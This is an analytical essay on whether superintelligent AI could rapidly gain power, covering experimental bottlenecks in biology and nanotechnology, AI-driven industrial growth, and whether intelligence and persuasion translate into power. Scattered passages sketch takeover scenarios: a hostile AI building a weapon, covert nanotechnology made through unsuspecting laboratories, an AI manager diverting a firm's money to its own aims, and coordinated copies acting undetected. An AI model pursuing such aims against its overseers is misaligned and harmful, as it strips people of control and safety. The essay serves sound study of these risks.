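Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and the projects are often small and poorly funded. Many discoveries also seem to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

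The delay over CRISPR was partly due to a lack of insight, but biologists also had to do experiments first to find out what the system did in bacteria and which of its parts cut DNA. A superintelligence might have suggested the right experiments years earlier, but it could not have skipped them all.

If discoveries came ten times as often but every new treatment still needed five years of testing, the number of treatments reaching patients would hardly change for five years and then rise tenfold. The first new treatment would arrive sooner only if testing also became faster.

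People can shorten tests when they want to. In January 2020, Moderna finished designing its COVID vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it 11 months later, although vaccines had usually taken years. Governments paid for the work in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and infections were so common that the main trial soon produced a result. Even so, testing took far longer than design, so a superintelligence that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only two days.

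### Proteins, materials and robots

AI has already replaced some experiments in the study of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 can often predict it in minutes with similar accuracy. By 2022, the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

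AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had measured over five decades. Those measurements made many later experiments unnecessary. A superintelligence could probably avoid many experiments in other fields that have a large, consistent set of measurements, but most fields do not yet have one.

AI can also design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), by Joseph Watson, David Juergens and colleagues, reported that 19% of its designs worked in the laboratory, about 100 times the rate of earlier methods. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, reported an average success rate of 46%.

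Antibodies are harder to design, but Chai Discovery announced in 2025 that about 16% of its designs had attached to their targets. It tried at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets, found at least one that attached for half of the targets, and took about two weeks from design to result. In Luuk's terms, these programs have greatly raised the share of useful tests, at least for this task. But a protein that attaches to its target may still do nothing useful in a patient.

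Materials are also quick to test on a small scale. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Claudio Zeni, Robert Pinsler and colleagues used Microsoft's program MatterGen to design a crystal with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the suggested crystals in a laboratory and measured 169 gigapascals. The result is promising, but a useful material must also be cheap to make and may have to last for years in a battery or an engine.

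Robots can run such tests day and night. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that their automated laboratory in California had made 41 of 58 planned materials in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Its software had often mistaken a known compound for a new one. The robots had worked quickly, so the main weakness was in interpreting the results, which a more intelligent system should do better.

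Some biology can now proceed in a similar way. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. The robots ran thousands of reactions at a time, so the work took only six rounds. Each result came quickly, but testing a treatment for a disease that develops over ten years would be slower.

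### Drugs designed with AI

By November 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. It also reports that about 70% of drugs typically pass phase 1 of clinical trials, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 33% pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works. Then 25% to 30% of the drugs that pass phase 2 also pass phase 3, which tests their effectiveness in many more patients. At these rates, only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

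AI seems to have helped mainly in phase 1 trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also reports that the early advantage may not last. One prominent failure, a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS, never got beyond an early trial.

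Ten drugs are too few to establish this pattern, but it has a plausible explanation. Chemists have a lot of data on what makes a molecule safe and easy for the body to absorb. But whether blocking a particular protein will cure a disease depends on the whole body, and much of the evidence comes only from giving the drug to patients.

Three candidates had reached phase 3 or gone beyond it by late 2026.

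| Drug | Disease | Part played by AI | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | Clear or almost clear skin in 69% to 71% of patients, against 11% to 13% on placebo | US decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Suggested both the target and the molecule | Lung capacity rose 98 ml on the top dose and fell 20 ml on placebo, in a 12-week trial of 71 patients | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
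| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | None yet from phase 3 | Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, it completely cleared patients' skin more than twice as often as Sotyktu, an approved drug of the same type, BioPharma Dive reports. But it is weak evidence of what AI can do alone, because other companies were already working on the same target and Nimbus, which discovered the drug, had spent a decade on its own version. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

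Rentosertib depended much more on AI. Insilico began the project in 2019 and had a molecule ready for safety studies about 18 months later, a stage that often takes several years to reach. If phase 3 keeps to its schedule, its main results will come about ten years after the project began. A superintelligence that designed the molecule in a day would have saved only about 18 months of that time.

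It could save more by choosing better drugs. If every candidate it sent to trials worked, the same number of trials would produce about 15 times as many successful drugs. Trials of very effective drugs can also be smaller, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, but doctors still have to treat each patient in the rentosertib trial for a year, and some side effects take even longer to appear.

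A hostile AI making a weapon would not need anyone's approval and would not care about side effects. It would only need to find out whether the weapon worked. It could therefore skip years of trials, but it would still need materials and a laboratory, and a pathogen's spread among people is difficult to predict without releasing it.

### Molecular nanotechnology

A machine that made later experiments very fast would be the hardest case for the view that technology must wait for experiments. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed one in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out many of the details in *Nanosystems* (1992). Its arms and conveyor belts, far smaller than a cell, would position reactive molecules so that each one bonded where the designer wanted. Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram factory of this kind could make a kilogram of products in about an hour.

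Such a factory needs an enormous number of arms. A single arm placing one atom a second would take more than a quadrillion years to assemble a gram of carbon. Drexler therefore suggested machines that could copy themselves. If a machine and each of its copies took 1,000 seconds to make another, there would be about 68 billion machines after ten hours. In practice, they would soon run short of energy or raw materials, as bacteria do.

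At the end of Yudkowsky's story, the humans secretly persuade alien laboratories to make specially designed proteins, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into simple machines, which build better ones. The plan takes three of the aliens' days, from first conversation to working nanotechnology.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in a 2001 article that Drexler's machines were impossible for two reasons. To control a reaction, a machine would have to guide every atom near the site, and there is not enough room for so many "fingers". The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

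Drexler replied that the machines would not have a finger for each atom. Ribosomes in cells already build proteins by holding molecules in the right place. In their published 2003 debate, Smalley answered that such natural machines work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler proposed working without water, so ribosomes show that some molecular factories are possible, but not that his would be.

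Other objections concern engineering. In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones pointed out that heat constantly shakes objects of this size and that their surfaces tend to stick together. Living cells make use of both effects, but Drexler's stiff, precise parts would have to resist them. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually be, and recommended experiments.

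In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. To build a working factory, engineers would still have to test whether a tip could place several kinds of atom, release them every time, and repeat this millions of times without damage. They would then have to find out whether moving parts kept their shape, how much heat they produced, and whether a complete machine could build another.

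Accuracy would matter a great deal. If a part needs a million steps and one step in a million goes wrong on average, about 37% of parts will be perfect. If one step in a thousand goes wrong, practically none will be. A designer could add spare parts and ways of correcting errors, but would first need to know which errors occur.

Yudkowsky's plan avoids building a precise machine at the start, but its proteins would have to work together on the first attempt. Suppose the first machine needs 20 new proteins, and each has a 46% chance of working, which was the success rate for BindCraft's proteins. The chance that all 20 work is about one in five million. If a superintelligence could raise each protein's chance to 99%, the chance that all 20 work would be 82%. It could also order ten versions of every protein, but it would need to test which ones worked.

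Building the first machine might therefore take anything from one attempt to many years of failed prototypes, depending on how well a superintelligence could predict the behaviour of molecules that nobody has made. Each round of protein tests might take a couple of weeks at today's speeds. Once the superintelligence had a machine that could build and test new versions of itself, the wait between experiments could fall to hours or less. How long people would have to notice and stop such a project would then depend mostly on how long the first machine took to build.

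## Could AI-run firms outgrow the human economy?

A trader with a superintelligence would soon run short of mispriced shares, but a manufacturer can keep making new goods to sell. An AI-run firm could design a cheaper car, sell millions of them and spend the profit on more factories. If it kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, it would eventually produce more than all other firms combined. How large the firm could grow depends partly on how much it gains from better thinking with the same machines, materials and workers.

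### Why cheap thinking might soon stop helping

AI is getting cheaper much faster than the other things firms need. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The machines, buildings and other capital that US firms use grew by only 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, divide production into intelligence, meaning anything people could do remotely, and physical work. They argue that the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. In Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, the example is a baseball player. An infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because the player's muscles can move only so fast. A simple version of the argument is

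output = 1 ÷ (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

Here I is intelligence and P is physical capacity, and both start at 1. If a car factory doubles I through better management but adds no machines, so that P stays at 1, its output rises by a third. If it raises I without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero but the second stays at 0.5, so even a perfect manager could never more than double the factory's output.

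The firm could escape this ceiling by using its intelligence to build more physical capacity, which raises the ceiling in proportion. It could also escape if thinking is a good substitute for physical work, as when a video call replaces a business trip. The table uses the same formula as the earlier example about AI research, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 for complements and 1.33 for substitutes.

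| Intelligence (I) | Output, complements, P = 1 | Output, complements, P = 10 | Output, substitutes, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.8 | 120 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 20 | Unlimited |

Even where there is a ceiling, it may be high. The formula gives equal weight to thinking and physical work, but Kording and Marinescu's own simulations use a σ of 0.6 and give physical work a weight of only 0.2. With those values and the same starting point, output could rise about elevenfold before levelling off. Kording and Marinescu chose the 0.2 weight to illustrate a pattern in wages, so neither weighting is a measurement.

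### How easily can thinking replace physical work?

Nobody has measured σ for thinking and physical work. Kording and Marinescu took their 0.6 from research on how easily US manufacturers replace workers with machines. Most such estimates are well below one, according to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. But factory workers do both kinds of work, and some machines do one and some the other, so 0.6 could be far too high or far too low.

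Barnett has argued that the value is much higher because remote work can readily replace in-person work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that a single average for the whole economy cannot rule out a bottleneck. If software could easily replace half of all in-person services, such as bank branches, but none of the other half, such as plumbing, substitution would look easy until software had replaced the first half. The estimates for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* also depended heavily on a single assumption.

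The COVID pandemic was a rough test of how much work can be done remotely. About 60% of US workers could work from home at its height, so a large share of work needs no physical presence. But pupils did significantly worse in school districts that taught online, even though the lessons covered the same subjects.

Kording and Marinescu also point to computers, which became enormously cheaper but added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This fits their argument, but computers at that time could do only a small part of the thinking in most jobs, so their history is weaker evidence about a machine that could do all of it.

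Other economists describe the limit in terms of weak links, the slow tasks that hold back the rest of a chain. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such links. The same dependence makes an economy easy to damage, because breaking one link can stop everything that relies on it.

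*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The gains may still take decades to build up. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes the paper as suggesting that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable sometime after 2100.

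Their results depend heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than six years. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30%.

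### Robots that build robots

The saturation argument depends on physical capacity staying fixed or growing slowly. People who expect an "industrial explosion" think AI would remove that limit by running robots that build factories and more robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

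Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that explosive industrial growth would probably follow. It estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories build things atom by atom, much as Drexler proposed. They discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, but most of the published calculations concern the second phase.

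The most detailed estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Starting from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the whole US industrial system could copy itself. Suppose a group of factories, mines and power stations is worth $100 billion, and in a year it can replace whatever wears out and make another $80 billion of the same mix. If the new facilities start producing immediately, the group doubles in under a year.

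Today's economy is far below that rate because there would be no workers for the extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the shortage of workers. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, doing a job that pays a person $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder's estimates, including those in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* and *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, assume that machines can do all the work.

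| Assumption | Time for the automated economy to double |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, all output reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computers ten times as expensive, factories used as much as today | Just over two years |
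| Production methods redesigned for machines | Four to eight months |

The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes few robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation, by the same estimate, would double in about four years and again in another two.

A small automated sector could still overtake the rest of the economy fairly soon. Suppose it starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest, which grows by 2% a year. If the automated sector doubles every year, it overtakes the rest in just over ten years. If it grows by 13% a year, it takes about 67 years.

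Binder also responds to the weak-link argument. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the workers could learn the remaining task quickly, as they could with stacking shelves. If the task were surgery, most former clerks and drivers would need years of training, and growth would stall much earlier.

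Computer chips are another possible bottleneck. A reader of part 1 doubted that the industry could double its output of advanced chips every year, given its complexity and long lead times. Binder replied that chips are only a small fraction of the physical capital required, but had not investigated the problem in detail and accepted that it might not show up in the tables if they count chipmaking as part of a larger industry. Raw materials seem less of an obstacle. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little, although cheap oil would run out once the economy was several times larger.

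Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Robot owners could sell their robots' output to one another for as long as they wanted more factories. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* includes Binder's argument that competition would make restraint unstable. A country that chose slow growth would soon have a much smaller industrial base than one that did not.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Kording and Marinescu expect people to keep the physical jobs because robots are getting cheaper slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. Binder answers that the hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and later used them for surgery. Such machines lack a cheap operator, which a superintelligence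 would supply.

Binder has the stronger case on price, since at his wage rate even a $300,000 robot would pay for itself in about 14 months. But nobody has yet shown that a cheap robot can do a construction worker's job around the clock for years without breaking down. Moorhouse (2026) is an interview with Binder, and someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

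### When would a lead become permanent?

Rivals can build robots too. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, examines whether the first country or group of firms to build them would stay ahead. It models a leading economy and a lagging one, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

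Each of these gaps tends to widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the lead tends to narrow as the follower copies the leader's technology and the leader runs out of easy new uses. Sytsma says that the leader has a decisive economic advantage when the lead keeps widening despite this, and nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time.

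If hardware is plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up AI research, the lead grows when

learning from use × extra use from better AI > closing rate of the quality gap × closing rate of the use gap

Suppose each gap would close by 20% a year if left alone, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If each gap also adds 10% of its own size to the other every year, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the lead shrinks by about 10% a year. If each adds 30%, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the lead grows by about 10% a year. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the original lead, so a tiny lead can become permanent in an economy where the gaps feed each other strongly, while a huge one can disappear where they do so weakly.

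A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead. The leader has more income to spend on chips and power stations, so it can ease its own shortage faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, because nobody knows the real ones. In about 21% of the runs, the lead tended to disappear. In 28%, it tended to grow, but the leader's income was still less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years. In the other 51%, it had reached at least 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to get that far ahead.

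These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose. In 96% of the hundredfold cases, a wider quality gap made the gap grow faster, as it would under recursive improvement. Sytsma let the strength of this feedback range from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. Of the roughly 1,500 runs where it was negative, only 82 (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a permanent lead unless AI greatly speeds up its own development.

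It also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes Kording and Marinescu's ceiling from the start. It leaves out alliances and political reactions. Sytsma presents the results as an account of how a lead could last, not as forecasts.

The model is more informative about when a follower could still catch up. Sytsma tested policies that the follower adopted only once the leader had five times its income. The strongest policy restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its investment in hardware. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the quality gap was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12% where it was. Acting earlier generally worked better.

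### What AI had done to the economy so far

The measured effects of AI on productivity across whole economies are small, though the available studies are from 2025 or earlier. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Americans who used generative AI in late 2024 reported saving 5.4%, which came to 1.4% across all workers. The gains were much larger in experiments Kording and Marinescu cite on particular jobs, where AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%.

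Kording and Marinescu think these results are consistent with saturation. Limited use seems at least as good an explanation, because a firm that has hardly used AI cannot have exhausted its benefits. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 report in which only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, while 40% had introduced general ones. The studies also predate AI agents that can complete tasks that take a skilled person a day.

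Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, a rough guide to what customers pay for data centres, at about $103 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That is about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of the world's output, which is near the bottom of the range in the RAND simulations. In those simulations, investment in AI hardware ranges from 0.3% to 10% of output, and Sytsma compares the highest level to wartime mobilisation.

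New technology usually takes years to spread. Smartphones, which Sytsma used as a guide, took four years to go from 10% of Americans to 50%. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, because adopting them would be more like hiring skilled staff than installing a new kind of machine.

Someone still has to check what AI workers do, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this checking will become the main limit on growth. The first successful AI products produced short texts, pictures and pieces of code, which a customer can check in seconds. Checking a year of an AI manager's decisions takes much longer. A firm that skipped the checks could outgrow its more careful rivals for a while, but it would also accumulate unnoticed mistakes.

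### Who would receive the proceeds?

An AI cannot legally own property today, so an AI-run firm's profits would belong to its shareholders. But the AI might still have considerable control. Hired managers already direct companies they do not own, and an AI manager could spend the firm's money on its own aims if the owners could not follow its decisions.

Customers would get much of the benefit if several firms had similar AI. Suppose a firm learns to make a $30,000 car for $10,000. It can keep most of the difference until its rivals can do the same, and then the price will fall towards $10,000. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. An AI firm would keep far more if its lead became permanent in Sytsma's sense.

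Workers have usually shared in such gains because machines were of little use without them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers. When there are too few hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands become more valuable. If machines could do all the work, owners could keep adding machines without hiring more workers. Trammell and Patel therefore expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality, with most wealth going to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

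Wages might rise before they fall. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, cheap intelligence first makes everyone more productive, but later so many people move into physical jobs that wages there fall. If the amount of AI also doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. Kording suggests watching the share of workers in physical jobs, because in the model automation cannot lower wages unless that share rises. Catalini and colleagues expect high incomes to go to people who can check AI's work and insure others against its mistakes.

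Governments could claim a large part of the proceeds through taxes or ownership. They can also stop a factory from opening, and a factory is much harder to hide or move than a computer program. However, Binder doubts that many would keep the robots out for long, because a neighbour that allowed them would become vastly richer within a few years. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether an authoritarian state that lost the race to build advanced AI might still build industry fastest.

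Citizens would not necessarily share in a state's success. Binder points out that governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and a government that owned enough robots could do the same.

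## Does greater intelligence bring power over people?

To open a bank account, run a laboratory or build a factory, an AI would at first need people's help. If it could get that help whenever it needed it, it would need few other advantages. Sceptics doubt that intelligence brings this kind of power, because the most intelligent people rarely rule everyone else.

### Shared knowledge, authority and trust

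Warnings about AI often start from the idea that humans dominate other animals because we are more intelligent. Grace thinks this gets the source of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from knowledge built up over generations, and from banks and communications that let millions of strangers cooperate. Within Bob's society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

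On this view, an AI twice as clever as any person would only earn a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that was twice as good. Even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs.

An AI could probably absorb more of humanity's written knowledge than any person. But Grace points out that people's power also depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them. Humans can refuse to do any of these things for an AI, and they have a reason to refuse if they cannot tell what its goals are.

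In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) comes to a similar view by asking what intelligence means. If it is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A US president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. AI companies mostly train their models on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at these has little to do with power.

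### How clever are the people in charge?

Sweden has unusually good data on this, because its armed forces used to test nearly all young men at 18 or 19. The test of reasoning gave each man a score from 1 to 9, with 5 for the middle fifth and 9 for the top 4%. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their capacity for leadership, including their social maturity and emotional stability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these results to the men's later careers. The scores in the table are for men born between 1951 and 1980.

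| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
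| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores but much less power than mayors. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the jobs with the longest-range decisions pay more but seem to require less cognitive ability.

The same data show that leaders score well above average and that their scores rise with rank. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils score lower than councillors, who score lower than mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of this, since councillors' lead over their own brothers is 70% as large as their lead over the whole male population.

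In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, interview rating and height. But for every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 other managers who scored better on this combination than the median one and did not run a large company during the seven-year study.

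Intelligence has a similarly modest link with income. Grace quotes a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Across many studies, the correlation between test scores and income is about 0.2 to 0.3, so differences in scores account for less than a tenth of the differences in income.

Researchers disagree about whether average cognitive ability keeps rising with income among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau in Finland, where average ability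 rose more and more steeply towards the top. Terviö could not explain the difference.

The two countries differ less in the ability of their top earners. The Swedish plateau is one standard deviation above the mean, or about the 84th percentile, and the top 1% of Finnish earners had an average score at the 80th percentile. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company is in the same range. People at the top are therefore clearly brighter than average, but few are geniuses.

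### What the correlations can show

These figures all come from humans, who may differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from us. Grace replies that human differences are not so small. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while a typical amateur may be only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. If intelligence mattered much more than money, allies or social standing, we should see clever people take control more often.

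However, we should expect only a modest lead in test scores if leaders need many qualities at once. Suppose people reach parliament according to a single measure of suitability, which combines intelligence with charm, ambition, contacts and luck. Sweden has 349 members of parliament and about seven million adults, so each member would be among the most suitable 1 in 20,000. If suitability follows a bell curve, the average member is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and

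members' average intelligence = 4.1 × correlation between intelligence and suitability

with intelligence also in standard deviations above the mean. Over six elections, Dal Bó and colleagues found that male members scored 0.84 standard deviations above average. The correlation would then be about 0.2, which makes intelligence one useful quality among many.

Even with a correlation that low, extreme intelligence could matter enormously. In this example, someone average in every other way would need to be about 20 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence to match a typical member of parliament. No human comes close, since only about one person in 3.5 million is even five standard deviations above the mean. A superintelligence might be more than 20 above it.

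But the calculation assumes that enough intelligence can make up for any other lack. If only citizens can stand for election, or if voters refuse to elect a machine, no amount of intelligence would get an AI elected. Grace also separates two easily confused claims, that those with more power may tend to gain still more and that those with more intelligence may tend to gain power. If both are true, a clever newcomer could still fall further behind a less clever rival who started with money, allies and legal rights.

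### Groups, copies and social skill

Believers reply that we should compare groups instead of individuals, and Patel partly agrees. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is much more strongly linked to the success of nations than to the income of individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

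The national IQ figures are weak evidence, because wealth pays for the schools and food that raise test scores, and some countries' averages come from small, unrepresentative samples. The history of empires is more convincing. Societies with better technology and organisation have repeatedly conquered others whose members were probably just as clever. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

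One reader of Patel's essay answered that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it learns. Another, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, imagined thousands of near-identical copies pursuing a common goal in ways that people could hardly detect. Human organisations put much of their effort into getting members to work towards the same end, which loyal copies might do with very little effort. But their loyalty to one another would not make anyone else obey them, just as a company with 10,000 perfectly devoted employees still needs customers, suppliers and permits.

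Charm, timing and a sense of whom to trust also come from the brain, so an AI might excel at them. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. An AI that learned politics as thoroughly as today's models learn programming would be nothing like the unworldly physicist sceptics imagine.

Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence would give an AI much more power over people. Being cleverer does little to help someone talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The comparison has a weakness, because most adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. An AI could also offer people money or useful work, just as an owner can offer a dog steak in exchange for the bone. Researchers can test how well AI persuades adults by argument alone.

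### Persuasion experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest tests so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to those of people who had no such conversation. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

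A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found a longer-lasting change when a model argued with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Evidence against a specific factual claim may change minds more lastingly than arguments about policy.

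Other experiments compared AI with human persuaders. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, the odds that they would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater, though the plausible range is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment that tested four models, all of which changed opinions on immigration more than human persuasion did.

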